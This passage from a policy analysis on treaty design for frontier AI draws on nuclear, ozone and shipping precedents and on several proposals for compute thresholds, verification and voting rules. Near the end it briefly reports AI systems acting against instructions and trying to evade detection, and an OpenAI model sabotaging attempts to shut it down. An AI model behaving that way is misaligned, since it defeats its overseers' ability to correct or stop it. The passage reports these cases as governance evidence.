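| Test ban | End of the Cold War | Monitoring network | Expert group from 1976 | General Assembly |
| Arms trade | None | National reports | None | General Assembly |

The discoveries of the early 1990s affected both nuclear and biological weapons, so a shock alone was not enough to make vague rules precise. The IAEA had staff who could draft rules and test sampling, and enriching uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such organisation, and a legitimate laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. Because the two cases differed in both respects, the comparison cannot establish which difference mattered more.

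Moving negotiations to a second forum is useful only if the treaty can work without the countries that object. A country that destroys its landmines protects its own farmers whatever its neighbours do, so supporters of a ban could leave out the United States and Russia. Inspections for biological weapons would achieve much less if the countries under suspicion stayed away. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons, who in November 2026 won only a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, would face the same question if they left the CCW.

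American power explains the contrast between nuclear and biological weapons about as well as any of the four conditions. The United States pressed for the Additional Protocol, whose burden fell mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, and rejected the biological protocol, which would have sent inspectors to American companies and laboratories. But the United States could not stop the landmine ban, and even with American support, the Additional Protocol needed an inspection method that other governments trusted.

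## Drafting a frontier AI agreement that can tighten

Governments have no equivalent of the IAEA for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). They could create one in a first agreement even if they cannot yet agree on strict duties, provided the agreement is easy to change later.

### The main proposals

Villalobos and Maas observed in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024) that few proposals for governing AI have dealt with treaty design. One exception is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It proposes a convention with general aims and separate protocols. The protocol on safety would sort AI into four tiers. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and riskier ones would need a licence based on common standards. Only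 a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems. Nobody could develop systems that pose an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed.

A council would make the political decisions, a commission would advise on the science, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, and every country should eventually follow it. The proposal's summary gives no voting rule for the council, which matters because under consensus one member could keep its own company's system out of a stricter tier.

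*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for stricter duties, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The United States and China would form an executive council and could admit other powerful states. The drafters want few parties to have a say in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. But if the two founders must agree on each change, either could still block it.

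The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, was less detailed and set a tighter deadline. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable limits that no AI developer may cross. They wanted robust enforcement but did not specify a voting rule. With less than four weeks left, governments have no such agreement and do not seem to be negotiating one.

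The nearest thing to it is a joint statement that 21 countries and the European Commission issued exactly a year after the Call. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories asked for mandatory testing before release and assessment by qualified outside experts. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not.

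In November, Guterres in effect set a new deadline. At a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### Six tools for limiting an objector's power

A country that objects to a treaty can block its adoption. It can also block later changes, delay them by doing nothing, dispute the evidence, or stay outside the treaty while other countries bear the costs. Drafters have a way to counter each of these tactics.

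| Tool | What an objector can no longer do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical annexes changed by vote | Veto a new number or test | Some states will not join a treaty that can bind them against their will |
| Tacit acceptance | Delay a change by not ratifying it | States that object in time may escape the change |
| Low threshold for entry into force | Stop the treaty from starting | It may start without the states that matter most |
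| Review dates | Keep a subject off the agenda | Opponents get a regular chance to weaken the text |
| Benefits reserved for members | Stay out at no cost | Members have to share something valuable |
| Standing technical body | Stall by disputing the evidence | Money, and fights over appointments |

Drafters can put the duty in the main text and the details likely to change in a technical annex that is easier to amend. The 1973 convention on trade in endangered species works this way. Two-thirds of the parties voting can add a species to its lists, and the trade limits apply 90 days later to every party that has not entered a reservation. The ozone treaty allows no such reservations to its adjustments. An AI annex could hold a compute threshold, a list of required tests and deadlines for reporting incidents.

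Tacit acceptance treats a government's silence as consent to an amendment. When an amendment needs ratification instead, a parliament that never votes can delay it as effectively as one that rejects it. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two-thirds of its parties to accept each amendment, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect.

The 1974 convention that replaced it uses tacit acceptance. A committee adopts a change by a two-thirds vote and sets a deadline for objections, normally two years away. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object by then, or if the objecting parties have at least half of the world's merchant shipping tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline for everyone except the objectors. Governments can also shorten the wait. After the September 2001 attacks, they adopted security rules for ships and ports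 in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004.

The tonnage test protects the largest shipping countries. An AI treaty might use computing power in the same way, but the United States has about 75 percent of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers, so it could then block any change alone. If the treaty could enter into force only once its members held more than a quarter of that capacity, the United States could also prevent that by staying out. Requiring 15 ratifications from any countries would avoid this problem, but the treaty might then take effect without any major AI developer.

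Review dates are weak if the review needs consensus, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's conferences show. Drafters can strengthen them by changing what happens when a review ends without agreement. For example, a compute threshold could fall by two-thirds every year unless two-thirds of the parties vote to keep it. An objector would then need many allies to stop the tightening, which it could block alone under a consensus rule.

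Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure to attract members. This could appeal to poorer countries, since participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. But members must be able to trust that their access will last. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its models after an American export-control decision. The Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed to parliament that European users had lost access with no European say in the matter and no right of appeal.

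A standing technical body can test methods and draft rules before a crisis creates demand for them, as the IAEA's staff did. The UN's scientific panel could supply some of the evidence, but its reports are not allowed to prescribe policy. An AI agency would also need a secure budget and appointments that no single government could block.

Negotiators have to adopt these tools along with the treaty, so an objector has a last chance to refuse them. Oil producers did this when they rejected voting in the climate talks. In the example of the five governments, the reluctant one accepts nothing above 4. If it expects later votes to raise a text from 3 to 7, it may refuse to sign at 3. Allowing governments to opt out of particular changes would make the tools easier to accept but less effective.

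### One clause, from vague to exact

The sentence "States should address severe risks from frontier AI" scores 1 on the precision checklist because it names states, and few governments would object to it. The table adds one element at a time.

| Element | Wording added or changed | Score | Probable objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Each party shall ensure that developers in its territory" address the risks | 1 | United States |
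| Act | Developers may not release a frontier model "until independent experts have tested whether it can help make biological weapons or escape human control" | 2 | United States; China, if the experts are foreign |
| Threshold | "Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations" replaces "a frontier model" | 3 | United States, perhaps France |
| Deadline | "From 1 January 2028" | 4 | States with no testing institute |
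| Check | "An international agency shall inspect the tests and training records every year" | 5 | China, United States |
| Consequence | "Parties shall stop selling AI chips to a party in breach until it complies" | 6 | China, United States |

The first change does not raise the score, but it makes the clause binding and extends it to private companies. Canada and the United Kingdom, which sided with the United States against covering companies in the Council of Europe talks, seem to have changed position. Canada signed the September call for mandatory testing. That month, the British foreign secretary told the UN Security Council that he wanted a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). At the same meeting, Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure".

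The 21 countries support the act, as do some of the companies it would bind. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic also suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. China has called for global governance of AI, but Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks China cannot accept outside access to its companies' confidential model weights and training processes. China could more easily accept a clause that let each country appoint its own experts, but other countries would find that arrangement harder to trust.

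The threshold determines which models the agreement covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, so a threshold of 10^24 would cover both and one of 10^25 would cover neither. France might ask for a higher figure, because it resisted strict duties during the AI Act negotiations, when it had a young developer to protect, although its foreign minister now wants international regulation.

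The date should cause the EU little trouble, because its own duties for such models already apply. Poorer countries may ask for extra time, as they did under the ozone treaty. Few of them have frontier developers, but a delay could let a company avoid the tests by moving there. Giving these countries access to foreign testers would be safer than exempting them.

Inspections would be much harder to agree on. The United States rejected them for biological weapons in 2001, partly to protect company secrets, and even the 21 countries asked governments only to consider a body to verify compliance. Their statement does not seem to include a penalty. Stopping chip sales would be a weak threat against China, because American export controls already deny it many advanced chips. The threat would work only if joining the treaty had first given China better access, which the United States would be reluctant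 to grant.

Drafters could therefore stop at a score of 4, put the threshold and tests in an annex, and leave inspections and penalties for later. The first ozone limits, agreed in 1987, also scored 4 and gained the other two points within five years.

### Do exact numbers age too quickly?

Critics often object that a figure like 10^25 will soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. They also cite an estimate that a single innovation, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the number about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

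If the number of operations needed to train a given model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10^25 operations in 2026 would need only about 10^24 in 2028, far below the threshold. A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because as companies spend more on training, many models that are no longer at the frontier will cross it.

The table compares this trend with the time that governments have taken to tighten or carry out earlier agreements.

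| Change | Time taken | Fall in training operations needed over that time |
|---|---|---|
| UN promise of an AI panel to its detailed terms | 11 months | 2.7-fold |
| EU AI Act to its Code of Practice | 14 months | 3.6-fold |
| Ozone convention to the first limits | 2½ years | 16-fold |
| September 2001 attacks to port security rules in force | 2 years, 10 months | 22-fold |
| Climate convention to the Kyoto targets | 5½ years | About 400-fold |
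| Discoveries in Iraq to stronger nuclear inspections | 6 years | About 700-fold |

The larger figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows whether the trend will hold for six years. But even the ozone treaty, the usual model of success, would have been slow for AI. The two fastest changes did not need a new treaty. Governments had already agreed on who would fill in the details, and the panel's terms required little of them.

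The objection is therefore right about fixed numbers, but it is a weak argument for vague words. The meaning of "advanced" also changes as technology improves, and each government can decide for itself when it has changed. A number that negotiators can change quickly would be better. The two-year wait that is normal for shipping rules would be too long, because the operations needed could fall ninefold in that time. An ozone adjustment normally takes six months to apply, and at that rate the operations needed would fall by less than half before it did.

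Lowering the threshold on an automatic schedule could also help for a while. A threshold of 10^25 in 2028 would fall to about 3 × 10^24 in 2029 and 10^24 in 2030. Eventually, though, it would be low enough to cover ordinary computers, which governments could hardly monitor. Scher and colleagues think governments should not monitor them, and would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

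### What outsiders could verify now

Large training runs are the easiest activity to check because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical for this reason, but inspectors would first have to find the existing chips. They would initially need physical access, because methods for checking chips remotely are still at an early stage. The drafters expect the United States and China each to suspect the other of hiding chips.

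Their agreement would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. If training became more efficient, this limit would become outdated as quickly as a limit on operations. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations. But if training became three times more efficient every year, then after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about four weeks.

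It is much harder to verify how people use a model or what researchers have discovered. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, which leaves inspectors nothing to count. To verify research, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

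*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The worked clause depends on this kind of check, because an auditor can confirm that a test took place before release. It is harder to confirm that a model that passed the test is safe. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council that some systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection.

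### A small group, every country, or no agreement

Scher and colleagues want to start with the United States and China because most frontier development takes place there. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before a company elsewhere caught up, so other countries would have to join eventually. Two governments can also change a text faster than 190 can. But neither country seems willing to agree. Chatham House sees no incentive for the United States to constrain its own industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and it expects durable rules to come only after a crisis.

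The 21 countries that signed the September statement could start without the United States and China. They would find it easier to agree, and the EU has shown that governments with a large market can impose rules on American companies. But they could not inspect a data centre in Texas or stop a model that its developer never offers in their markets. The British government hopes to broker an agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it also works by consensus.

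The arguments for starting with every country are legitimacy and coverage. A government that helped write the rules has more reason to enforce them, and companies would have fewer places to go to avoid them. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports Guterres's argument that the UN's Global Dialogue gives every country a voice and its panel gives them the same evidence. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a single framework with annexes that governments can negotiate. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is also more open to oversight within the UN. But Chatham House sees a danger that the UN's reliance on consensus will lead governments to settle for the lowest common denominator. Letting governments vote when consensus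 fails would reduce that danger, though only for countries that stayed in the treaty after losing a vote.

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any agreement. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply while the Chinese government would help its own companies cheat. They also think that China wants limits because it is behind. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to AI through the cloud, and to develop AI as fast as possible. The American government also prefers national action. Donald Trump has called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). A week later, technology executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a meeting at the White House (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*,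 2026).

The risk of cheating is a good reason to avoid rules that nobody can check, but a weaker reason to reject limits on large training runs, because the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer also depend on knowing where chips go. They acknowledge that enforcement currently has gaps, citing a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted chips and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services.

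Their argument also depends on which danger is greater. Faster American development may help if the main danger is that China gets ahead, but it does little to prevent an American company from losing control of its own model. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged attempts to shut it down. An agreement to test for that behaviour could benefit both countries even if neither trusted the other on anything else.
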